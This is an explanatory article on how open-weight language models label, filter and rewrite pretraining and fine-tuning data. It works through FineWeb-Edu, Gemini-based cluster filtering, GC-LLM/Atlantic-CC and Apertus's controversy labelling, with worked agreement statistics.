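# Open-weight language models as filters and rewriters of training data, and how far their judgements can be trusted

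## What a language model does when it curates a dataset

Data curation means deciding which texts go into a machine-learning model's training set, and in what form. Builders of large language models (programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one) now give much of this work to other language models because there is too much text for people to review. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the K2 Team scored 7.75 billion web documents, which would take one person about 245 years at one second per document.

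Training data is mainly either pretraining data or fine-tuning data. Pretraining data is the bulk text, mostly web pages, books and code, from which a model learns language and most of what it knows. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens of it. Fine-tuning data is a much smaller set, often pairs of a request and a good response, on which developers train the model further. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a request to grade a web page by writing more requests. Fine-tuning on requests and responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which carries out the request, and curators use this kind of model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them.

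### Three jobs, one web page

Suppose a crawler, a program that copies web pages, brings back this one:

> Home > Tips > Kitchen. Limescale is the chalky crust that hard water leaves in a kettle. To remove it, fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water, wait an hour, and rinse twice. THIS WEEK: 3 descalers for the price of 2! 14 comments.

A labeller gives the page a category or a score. Its prompt contains the page and a rubric, which is the written instructions for scoring. If the rubric is a scale from 0 to 5 for how useful the page would be in a school lesson, the model might return a 3. With a different rubric, it could label the same page with a topic, such as "household", or answer yes to whether the page contains advertising.

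A filter is a rule that acts on the label. If the builders keep every page that scores 3 or more, the kettle page stays, but raising the cut-off to 4 removes it even though its label hasn't changed. Some filters select texts for removal, such as pages with dangerous instructions, so a "selected" page can be one that is removed from the dataset.

A rewriter produces a new version of the page for training. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested a dozen prompts, one of which begins "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ". For the kettle page, that prompt might produce one question on what limescale is and another on how to remove it, without the menu and the special offer. The rewrite is faithful if it contains what the source contains and no more. A version with "wait ten minutes" would be unfaithful, and so would one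 that added a correct sentence about acetic acid, because the source doesn't mention acids.

Models that rewrite or otherwise generate text also introduce their own patterns into a dataset, and this consistent shift is known as drift. When the K2 Team used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write programming exercises, 73% of the exercises ended with "Good luck!", and the team had to remove the phrase.

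### From a prompt to a full corpus

Most teams have a large model score only a sample of pages. A small model then learns to predict those scores, and the team applies a cut-off to the whole corpus. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant procedure since 2024. The educational web dataset FineWeb-Edu is the best-known example, and *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) is a clear example for German web text.

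The German team first prepared the prompts, borrowing a rubric for educational quality and writing their own for coherence and information value. Then they gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, 500,000 random pages, each cut off after 4,096 tokens.

In any such pipeline, a program must next extract the score from the model's answer, a step called parsing. Free-text answers are hard to parse because one like "somewhere between 2 and 3" contains no usable score. Idahl and colleagues restrict their model during generation to a fixed format with a fixed list of permitted values. The program can then parse every answer, though the scores may still be inaccurate.

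The team used the large model as a teacher. They trained three small student models on the 500,000 pages it had scored, each to predict one of the scores. They then selected three separate subsets of the corpus, one of pages with the top score for coherence, one of pages with the top score for information value, and one of pages with at least 3 for educational quality.

Selecting pages this way involves two approximations, because the teacher substitutes for a human reader and the student substitutes for the teacher. The loss from the second can be measured. In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B labelled 14 million web documents, and the smallest student, with 73 million parameters, worked from a numerical summary of each page's first 512 tokens. That student lost 7.5% in exact-match accuracy overall. The loss was 2.1% on timeliness, which usually shows in the opening paragraphs,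 and 17.4% on document type, which depends on the whole page. The German students had a similar limitation, since they received 1,024 tokens of each page and their teacher received up to 4,096.

Some teams combine several student classifiers. The K2 Team ran three small classifiers over its 7.75 billion documents, converted each score to one of 20 ranks, and used the highest of the three ranks to assign each document to a tier. About one document in eight reached the top tier. Other teams don't use a separate student classifier. Idahl and colleagues trained language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to label 18 properties of each document, and used the largest to produce more than three billion sets of labels. Rewriting has no comparable shortcut, because a model has to generate every new page.

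### Why builders choose open-weight models

Cost is the most obvious reason to use an open-weight model. *LittleLearner* (2026), which limits a model's training text to what American pupils learn by fifth grade, estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu at the price of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper closed models, would cost about $46 million. The 4-billion-parameter model of Idahl and colleagues takes roughly 10.3 hours to process a million documents on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, the K2-Horizon web corpus would take some 80,000 hours, or $240,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The comparison is rough because the documents and prompts differ, and much of the saving comes from the model's small size. Open models with 70 billion parameters are also expensive to run, and teams mostly use them on samples.

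A downloaded model also doesn't change. OpenAI reserves the right to update its services periodically in the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement*, so a prompt that gave the kettle page a 3 in spring may give it a 2 in autumn. With open weights, another team can rerun the same model with the same prompt and settings, but they still need the same pages. Held (2026) writes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that the Marin project ties its 152 source datasets to fixed versions wherever it can, but concedes that an exact repeat is impossible if owners later withdraw their text.

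Sensitive text can be another reason to use an open model. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to process protected health information unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum, and warns that some services are unsuitable for it even then. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines does not send its records to an outside provider. Closed services may also refuse to process some text. Idahl and colleagues had to label a small number of problematic documents by hand because providers' content filters sometimes blocked the requests.

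OpenAI bars customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, except for models that mainly classify or organise data and that the customer does not distribute. A company could therefore train a private quality classifier on labels from OpenAI's models but could not publish it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit training competing AI models, and its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows content categorisation tools but not models for open-ended text generation. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also prohibit developing competing models. Rewriting pretraining text for a rival general-purpose model would breach all three companies' terms. Labelling is less clear, because OpenAI's exception does not address a permitted classifier built solely to choose a competing chatbot's training data.

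An open licence removes most of this doubt. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to label 700,000 documents partly because the model's Apache 2.0 licence allowed the labels to be redistributed.

The same few model families recur in work published in 2026:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Job | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | rewriting worked solutions as study guides and dialogues; generating new text | *K2-Horizon* |
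| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | generating worked mathematics solutions | *K2-Horizon* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | labelling | *Tucano 2 Cool*; *Unlocking Latent Value* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | labelling | *Repetition over Diversity* |
| propella-1 4B | ellamind | labelling | Idahl and colleagues |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, Gemma 3 | Hugging Face, Google | rewriting | Niklaus and colleagues |

Several of these were well behind the best open models by the time the teams published. Qwen2.5, for one, dates from September 2024.

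### Measuring agreement with a reader

Builders check a labeller by comparing its answers with the labels people give the same texts. For example, a careful reader might keep only 30 of 1,000 web pages as teaching material, while the labeller keeps 50.

| | Reader keeps | Reader discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeller keeps** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Labeller discards** | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

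The two agree on 10 + 930 = 940 pages, or 94%, which sounds excellent. Precision is the share of the selected pages that the labeller should have selected: 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall is the share of the pages it should have selected that it did select: 10 of 30, or 33%. F1 combines the two in a kind of average that stays near the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.20 × 0.333 / 0.533 = 0.25

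Cohen's kappa starts from the raw agreement and subtracts what chance would produce. If labeller and reader had each kept pages at random, at their own rates of 5% and 3%, both would have kept a page with probability 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, and both would have discarded it with probability 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215. Chance alone gives an agreement of 0.923. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the labeller covers:

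kappa = (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.017 / 0.077 = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. In that study, three language models annotated the same material with identical prompts, and their pairwise kappas averaged 0.118.

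The gap between 94% and 0.22 arises because pages worth keeping are rare. A labeller that discarded all 1,000 pages would have a kappa of zero, yet it would agree with the reader 97% of the time, more often than the labeller in the table. The same effect occurs between people. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations with a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly everything fell in the class "correct". The paper adds an adjusted kappa that corrects for such imbalance, but for a yes-or-no label that measure is just twice the raw agreement minus one. The labeller in the table would score 0.88 on it despite wrongly keeping 40 pages. The four counts are more informative than any single figure calculated from them. Precision and recall mean little unless the report names the class, since the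 same table gives a precision of 98% for discarded pages.

Raising a filter's precision usually lowers its recall, and the right balance depends on the purpose. The *LittleLearner* team wanted a sharp upper limit on difficulty, so its filter discards almost everything above fifth-grade level, but it also keeps only 35–42% of the suitable texts in two test collections. The K2 Team's rule favours recall, because a text passes if any one of three classifiers gives it a high score.

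### Two standards of trust

One way to judge whether a curating model can be trusted is to measure its agreement with human readers, but the result depends on the readers. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, six people labelled 1,150 documents by subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level. Measured by average kappa, each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. The team took this as grounds for using models as the reference. It may equally mean that the categories were hard to apply, and it does not show who was right when a person and a model disagreed. Many teams use no human labels. Idahl and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.779 for their 4-billion-parameter model, measured against Gemini 3 Pro, so the score treats any habitual mistake of Gemini's as a correct answer.

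The other standard is the downstream test, which involves training a model on the curated data and measuring its performance. Niklaus and colleagues trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens for each main configuration, by default half rewritten and half original text, and averaged its scores over 12 benchmarks. Marin's team ran more than 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample each category of text. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines data quality as usefulness in training, regardless of the text's surface features.

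A labeller's judgements can match those of its readers perfectly and still favour text that does not help a model learn, because the rubric may reward the wrong qualities. Text that looks plausible can also fail to help. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a general instruction set together with question-and-answer pairs that language models had made from textbooks and other sources. The added pairs often lowered the models' scores, and the researchers argue that surface measures of quality would have missed the damage.

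Text that a reader would judge a failure may also still be useful for training. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic mathematics solutions unchecked. The team argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that the few bad steps are ordinary noise. This is plausible for random label noise, where errors occur regardless of a text's content, but much less so for systematic label noise, where errors concentrate on one kind of text and the model has no correct examples to offset them.

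Downstream results also depend on the size of the model and the choice of benchmarks. The K2 Team projected that the data mix that did best in its experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion. A benchmark also measures only what its questions cover. If a rewriter changed the kettle page's hour to ten minutes, and made a similar error on one page in a hundred, the average over 12 benchmarks might not change, but a person comparing the original page with the rewrite would see the error immediately.

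## FineWeb-Edu and Atlantic-CC: choosing web pages by a model's judgement

FineWeb-Edu is a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens of English web text that passed a filter for educational value. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released it in 2024. Meta had already used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3's training data, and Microsoft had selected web pages by "educational level" for its Phi-3 models, but neither company released its classifier or the filtered text. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes how Hugging Face built an open version.

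### From 460,000 scores to 1.3 trillion tokens

The pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the web and offers the copies for free. Simple rules on language, adult sites and repetition cut the collection to about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 20 trillion, and further rules, such as one against pages where few lines end in punctuation, left the 15 trillion that make up FineWeb, the parent dataset. Filtering by a language model's judgement began only after this, and it removed 92% of FineWeb.

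The teacher, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 460,000 random pages from a single snapshot of the crawl on a scale from 0 to 5. The team also tried two open-weight models from the French company Mistral, and tried pooling the scores of all three models, before settling on Llama 3 alone.

An additive rubric worked best of the prompt formats the team tried. The model checks one criterion at a time and adds a point for each one the page meets, whereas for a single rating it compares the whole page with a description of each grade and picks one. The page about descaling a kettle might get one point for explaining something and another for doing so coherently, but no third point because descaling isn't a school subject.

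In the prompt, Penedo and colleagues also told Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A high score therefore means that a page is suitable for teaching children and young teenagers. The score is a poor guide to specialised text, as the FineMed team found when building their medical dataset.

The student had two parts. An existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turns a page into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A linear regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

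score = w · v + b

Here v is the page's vector, w the list of weights and b a constant. Penedo and colleagues froze the embedding model and trained only w and b, on 410,000 of Llama 3's scores, so the student can use only what the vector captures. Topic and style are fairly easy to recover from the vector, but factual accuracy is much harder. A kettle page that recommends ten minutes in vinegar would probably get almost the same score as one that recommends an hour.

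The team rounded the student's scores to whole numbers and kept every page with at least a 3, so the actual cutoff was a raw score of 2.5. Running the student over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about $18,000 at $3 an hour. The team spent far more computing time, an estimated 80,000 hours, on training experiments to test its choices.

### What the F1 of 82% compares

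Penedo and colleagues tested the classifier on 50,000 scored pages they had held back, treating Llama 3's scores as the correct answers. At a threshold of 3, its F1 was 82%, which they describe as strong performance in picking out good educational text. The figure measures how well the classifier reproduces Llama 3's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

If precision and recall were both about 82%, then Llama 3 would have given less than a 3 to about 18 of every 100 pages that the student keeps. The paper doesn't say which class the F1 is for, so it could be an average over kept and discarded pages. If so, the F1 for kept pages alone may be lower. The team used the same 50,000 pages to choose the best version of the student during training, which inflates the score, though probably only slightly with so many pages.

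The team reports no human labels in its account of building and testing the classifier, though its members did read pages at other stages. For example, when one way of removing duplicates produced disappointing models, they looked at a 2013 snapshot and saw that the surviving pages had more advertisements and keyword lists than the deleted ones. One person could have checked the educational scores of 1,000 pages in a little over eight hours, at 30 seconds a page. That would have given a first estimate of how often a teacher would also give a 3 to a page that Llama 3 scored 3. The Apertus project later used volunteers' labels to choose a filter.

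### Where the models improved, and where they got worse

The main evidence for FineWeb-Edu comes from downstream tests. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset, keeping everything else the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, the score rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the margin over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

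The largest gain came on a test that closely resembles the rubric. This is good evidence that the filter selects what its prompt describes, but weaker evidence that it selects better text in general. Hugging Face found that cuts above 3 further raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which asks about practical physical tasks. Text like the kettle page would probably help with PIQA. Even at the chosen cut of 3, HellaSwag scores fell slightly in the long training run.

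Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and found that the classifier strongly favours topics such as education and history and reduces the share of business, law, entertainment and travel. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the model trained on FineWeb did better on broad web text, Reddit and a collection of tweets in African American English.

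A gain at a fixed training budget also doesn't show whether the gain would last with more training. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between curation that raises a model's final performance and curation that only reaches the same performance with less data. They show that if ordinary training already has the same objective as the test, selecting data can only speed up training and cannot improve final performance. Before any expensive curation, they propose training a model on uncurated data and comparing its loss on that data with its loss on the target text.

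FineWeb-Edu selects for school knowledge, which differs a good deal from the web at large, so its filter could provide both benefits. The clearest benefit was faster learning. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, whereas one trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion. The 350-billion-token runs used little more than 2% of FineWeb, so they were too short to show whether a model trained on the unfiltered text would eventually catch up.

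Benchmark gains can also come from contamination, meaning that test questions appear in the training data. A page of exam questions with answers looks highly educational, so if the questions come from a benchmark, the filter will help the model memorise the test. According to Common Crawl's summary, *Gaperon* (Godey and colleagues, 2026), a study with English and French datasets, provides evidence that neural quality filters amplify this contamination. The Marin project removes every document that shares a run of 13 words with a benchmark, and Held reports that this removed 13.66 billion tokens. Penedo and colleagues describe no such step for FineWeb-Edu, so contamination may account for some of its gain, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, which follows the rubric closely.

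The team chose a cut-off of 3 as a compromise between benchmarks, based on short training runs on 8 billion tokens from one snapshot. A cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many, and Hugging Face released that version too because its results were also strong. Any cut-off discards pages that fall just below it and treats those just above it the same as the best. Marin avoids this by sorting documents into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. It then fits a regression to its small training runs to estimate how benchmark scores depend on each group's share of the data. Low-scoring text can stay in the mix at a lower rate, which Held defends by arguing that much of the text a model is given in use will be messy.

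### The same prompt with another model

A score of 3 has a meaning only for a particular prompt and a particular model. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, a study from Google, gave the FineWeb-Edu prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the company's closed models. They also changed the way in which scores spread from a sample to the whole corpus. Instead of training a student, they:

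1. sort the corpus into a tree of clusters, with similar texts close together;
2. ask Gemini to score up to 100 random texts from a cluster;
3. keep the whole cluster if the average is high enough, and discard it if the average is low enough;
4. split the cluster into smaller ones if the average falls in between, and repeat.

To set the cuts, the team looked at Gemini's scores for 100,000 passages from each dataset. With the FineWeb-Edu prompt, it chose to keep clusters that averaged at least 1 out of 5 and discard those at 0.5 or below. It then had Gemini score the same passages with the team's own general prompt, which gives 40% of the weight to language quality, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety and reliability. Changing only the prompt raised the cuts to 3 for keeping and 1 for discarding.

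The effect of changing the model is harder to isolate because Llama 3's threshold of 3 applied to the student model's scores for single pages, while Gemini's threshold of 1 applied to cluster averages. A cluster that averages 1 can contain several pages that score 3. Still, a team that used the published prompt with Gemini and applied the published threshold of 3 to the cluster averages would presumably have kept far less text than it intended.

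The team trained models from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family from scratch on 172 billion tokens, and included FineWeb-Edu's original classifier in the comparison. It used three web datasets. FineWeb gives the most informative results, because C4, for example, contains only 173 billion tokens, and a selection of 172 billion would leave out almost nothing. These are the scores, in per cent, of the 4-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb:

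| Filter | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 71.1 | 78.4 | 25.4 |
| Original FineWeb-Edu classifier | 48.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 26.0 |
| Gemini with the FineWeb-Edu prompt | 47.3 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 27.9 |
| Gemini with the general prompt | 45.5 | 72.5 | 79.7 | 25.7 |

The original classifier again produced a large gain on ARC and a loss on HellaSwag, this time in another company's experiment with a different kind of model. All four models score close to chance on MMLU, so that column is not very informative. The general prompt improved ARC less, but it was the only one to improve HellaSwag. Simple instructions and factual product descriptions count as valuable under this prompt, so the kettle page would have a better chance of being kept. The two prompts gave similar average improvements across all eight benchmarks, even though they favour different abilities.

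Busa-Fekete and colleagues found that their method was better than the classifier at the two smaller model sizes and about equal at 4 billion parameters. They call this comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models for scoring. The methods also differed in how much text they scored. Gemini scored fewer than 10% of FineWeb's roughly six billion passages, but that could still mean hundreds of millions of prompts, compared with 460,000 for FineWeb-Edu.

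The study also includes a mathematical guarantee. On a scale from 0 to 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the average quality of the kept documents is at least

1 − β − √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N)

where 1 − β is the cut for keeping a cluster, K the number of clusters at the end and N the number of texts sampled from each. The team's cut for the FineWeb-Edu prompt was 0.2 and its N was 100. With 1,000 final clusters and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.32, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero and has no force. In practice the team relied on less cautious estimates. A larger sample would tighten the bound, but "quality" in the proof is by definition the score that the language model would give. The strongest possible version would guarantee agreement with Gemini, and a human reader has no place in the formula.

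### A written specification in place of a score

FineWeb-Edu has since fallen behind other datasets as training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's runs in which models with 8 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens from different datasets. The average score over ten tasks was 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 for DCLM (an open dataset from a large research collaboration), and 60.1 for the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC.

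FineWeb-Edu's size is another limitation. The K2-Horizon models that trained on 22 trillion tokens would have needed 17 passes over it. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, criticise both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM for discarding about 90% of the data. Their own dataset contains 6.3 trillion tokens, but 1.9 trillion are synthetic, so its better scores are not due to filtering alone.

In December 2026, Percy Liang introduced GC-LLM (Generative Curation with LLMs) in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*. A model receives the raw HTML of a page (the code a browser uses to display it) and a written specification of useful training data. It then either turns the HTML into training text or discards the page, without assigning a numerical score. Such a model could keep the kettle page's three sentences about limescale and leave out the menu and the special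 offer, whereas FineWeb-Edu had to keep or discard the whole page.

GC-LLM therefore also replaces text extraction, the step that turns HTML into plain text. Most pipelines leave this to a fixed program, and the choice of program affects the quality of the trained model. Penedo and colleagues got clearly better models when they extracted the text themselves, because Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too many menus and other standard page elements. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that the choice of extractor can change results by up to 10 percentage points on WikiTQ, a test of questions about tables, and by 3 on the programming test HumanEval.

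A fixed extractor can lose a table but doesn't add sentences that weren't on the page. A language model that writes out a page's text could change it, so GC-LLM's output raises questions of faithfulness as well as selection.

From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. These ratios imply that Nemotron-CC's method yields about ten times as many tokens as DCLM's. But Su and colleagues describe their dataset, Nemotron-CC, as four times larger than DCLM at similar quality, so such ratios probably depend heavily on the pool and on how a team counts duplicates.

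A higher yield is an advantage only if the additional text is useful. Liang tested this by training models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measuring their bits per byte on two sets of evaluation texts:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token)

Here B is the length of the evaluation text in bytes, and p is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. A model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. GC-LLM's data gave lower values than both DCLM and Nemotron-CC, by up to 12.9%. A reduction of that size would take a model from 0.80 bits per byte to about 0.70.

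These results can't be compared with FineWeb-Edu's gains on ARC and MMLU, because they measure how well a model predicts text, not how often it answers questions correctly. For small models, bits per byte has the advantage of changing gradually with every token, whereas a multiple-choice score can stay at the level of guessing for a long time, as the MMLU column above shows.

Liang does not name the curator LLM in the abstract or state whether its weights are open. GC-LLM therefore may not belong among the open-weight cases, even though Liang releases code and models that others can use to reproduce the data. The published evidence for the curator's judgement is entirely downstream, as the abstract includes no human evaluation of either its decisions to discard pages or the text it produced.

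### A student that outdoes its teacher

To process the whole web, Liang trained a cascade to imitate the curator. A cascade is a series of models in which models that need little compute handle the easy cases and pass on the rest. This one consists of FastText (a very fast text classifier), a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models, and BERT is an older transformer used mostly to label text. The result is Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, about 13 times the size of FineWeb-Edu.

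The cascade agrees with the curator on 94.6% of filtering decisions. What this means depends on how many pages the curator keeps. Suppose that the curator and the cascade keep the same share of pages, so that the 5.4% of disagreements divide equally between pages that only the curator keeps and pages that only the cascade keeps:

| Share of pages kept | Cohen's kappa | Cascade's selection that the curator also keeps |
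|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 73% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 46% |

When the curator keeps one page in twenty, more than half of the pages the cascade selects are ones the curator would have discarded. The 94.6% also covers only the decision to keep or discard a page, not how closely the cascade's extracted text matches the curator's.

Liang found that data from the cascade, which imitates the curator, was better than data from the curator itself. With the cascade's data, the best observed bits per byte fell by a further 5.3–9.1% for the models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. A student that agreed perfectly with the curator would have lost any benefit that came from departing from its decisions. Agreement is therefore useful for checking whether the imitation worked, but more agreement does not always mean better data.

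A little arithmetic shows how a student can also be closer than its teacher to a human reader. Let e be the share of pages on which the curator's decision differs from a careful reader's, and d the share on which the cascade differs from the curator. Let c be the proportion of those departures in which the cascade sides with the reader. Each departure either corrects an error or adds one, so the cascade differs from the reader on a share of

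e + d × (1 − 2c)

When e is 10% and d is 5.4%, the cascade's disagreement with the reader could range from 4.6%, if every departure from the teacher is a correction, to 15.4%, if every departure is a new mistake. The student agrees with the reader more often than its teacher does whenever c is above one half.

This can happen when the curator's errors are random. Suppose the curator correctly keeps nine out of ten recipe pages and discards the tenth for no consistent reason. A small student cannot learn which recipes the curator will discard, so it learns to keep them all, and most of its disagreements with the curator are corrections. Systematic errors have the opposite effect. If the curator discards every page written in a regional dialect, the student can easily learn to do the same, and the copied mistake counts as agreement.

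Corrected errors could explain the better models' lower bits per byte, but so could other differences. The cascade's text may help training in other ways, for instance by staying closer to the original page than the curator's text does. The cascade also takes little compute, so it can process many more pages, which may have helped by reducing repetition in training. And the pages on which the cascade departs from the curator may help a model learn even though a careful reader would agree with the curator.

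FineWeb-Edu also leaves open whether the student's disagreements with Llama 3 helped or hurt. Only about 8% of pages pass its filter, so the 460,000 pages Llama 3 scored would contain perhaps 40,000 that qualify, far too few for pretraining. The benchmark gains therefore all come from training on pages the student selected, and there is no model trained on Llama 3's own selection to compare them with.

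A small human check could settle part of the matter for Atlantic-CC. A reader would need to judge only about 400 pages, drawn at random from those on which the cascade and the curator disagree, without knowing which had kept each page. This would estimate c to within five percentage points.

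## Apertus: a filter chosen against volunteers' labels

Apertus is a family of open multilingual language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. The builders collected human labels on a sample and used them to choose the model that would sort part of the training data. The published account of FineWeb-Edu reports no such step.

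The team sorted the prompts to prepare for alignment, the last stage of training, in which a model learns from several scored answers to the same prompt. For most prompts, a model trained on people's preferences scored the answers. The team didn't want to rely on it for political and moral questions, because preferences vary between countries and cultures. For those prompts, Qwen3-32B scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles that the team wrote. The team also used Qwen3-32B to decide which prompts were controversial in this sense.

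*Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, describes the sorting as part of alignment. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, place it under supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage. They also write that the chosen classifier labelled the complete dataset. The technical report is more specific, so the labels probably covered the alignment prompts rather than the roughly four million fine-tuning examples.

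### Four models, four prompts

The rubric asks how far the answer to a prompt depends on the respondent's ideology:

- 0: not at all ("What is the capital of France?")
- 1: slightly, with broad agreement likely (the main causes of inflation)
- 2: ideology could influence the framing (how communities can reduce crime)
- 3: ideology shapes the content (whether parents may withdraw children from parts of the curriculum)

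The team later reduced this scale to a yes-or-no label. The prompt also forbids Chinese text and words such as "Low" in place of a number, presumably because earlier answers had caused parsing errors.

Volunteers from ETH Zurich and EPFL provided 800 labels. The team then tested four open-weight models with four prompts each and measured how often each combination matched the volunteers, in per cent:

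| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | **73.4** | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 71.0 | 72.4 | 59.3 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

Qwen3-32B was the worst of the four models with the first prompt and the best with the second. A team that had tried only one prompt could easily have chosen a different model. Llama's score was 12 points lower with the third prompt than with the first, a much larger difference than that between any two models' best results.

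The team chose Qwen3-32B with the second prompt. After sorting, it had 380,537 uncontroversial prompts and 72,698 controversial ones, which include some it added from two other collections.

### What an accuracy of 73% means

Any score from a sample is uncertain. If a reader checks 50 of a filter's decisions and finds 44 correct, the best estimate is 88%, but the true rate could be a good deal lower. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a proportion p from n texts:

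(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.88 and n = 50, the interval is (0.918 ± 0.098) / 1.077, or about 76% to 94%. With 500 texts, the same 88% would give an interval of about 85% to 91%.

For Apertus, n is the number of prompts, which is smaller than the number of labels because several volunteers judged each prompt. All twelve accuracies for the Qwen and Llama models match whole numbers of correct answers out of 214, so the test set probably had 214 prompts with nearly four labels each. Qwen3-32B's best result would then be 157 correct, with an interval of 67% to 79%. Qwen2.5-VL would have had 155 correct with the same judging prompt, so the test gave little reason to choose one over the other. Like FineWeb-Edu's F1, the 73% is probably a little inflated, because the team picked the best of 16 results on the same test prompts.Scoring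 the chosen model on a second set of labels, kept aside until after the choice, would have avoided this.

The volunteers often disagreed among themselves. They were unanimous on 52% of prompts, two volunteers agreed 66% of the time, and on average 83% of the labels for a prompt matched the majority. If these figures refer to the yes-or-no label, they allow a rough comparison between the model and a volunteer. Assume that the 73% is measured against the majority and that the model's mistakes don't depend on how divided the volunteers were. The model then agrees with a randomly chosen volunteer either because both match the majority or because neither does:

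0.73 × 0.83 + 0.27 × 0.17 = 0.65

That is about as often as two volunteers agree with each other. Qwen3-32B may therefore have been about as reliable as one more volunteer, and the low accuracy mainly reflects how inconsistently people apply the category. The volunteers all came from two Swiss technical universities, and people elsewhere might apply it differently.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish controversial prompts that Qwen3-32B missed from uncontroversial ones that it marked as controversial. If it had mislabelled 27% of the prompts in each group, it would have marked at least 27% of the whole pool as controversial, but it marked at most 16%. Either the test prompts were harder than the pool, or most of the mistakes were controversial prompts that it missed. Misses are more harmful here because they send prompts to the general preference model that the team wanted to avoid. Sending a mathematics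 question to the Charter by mistake probably does little harm.

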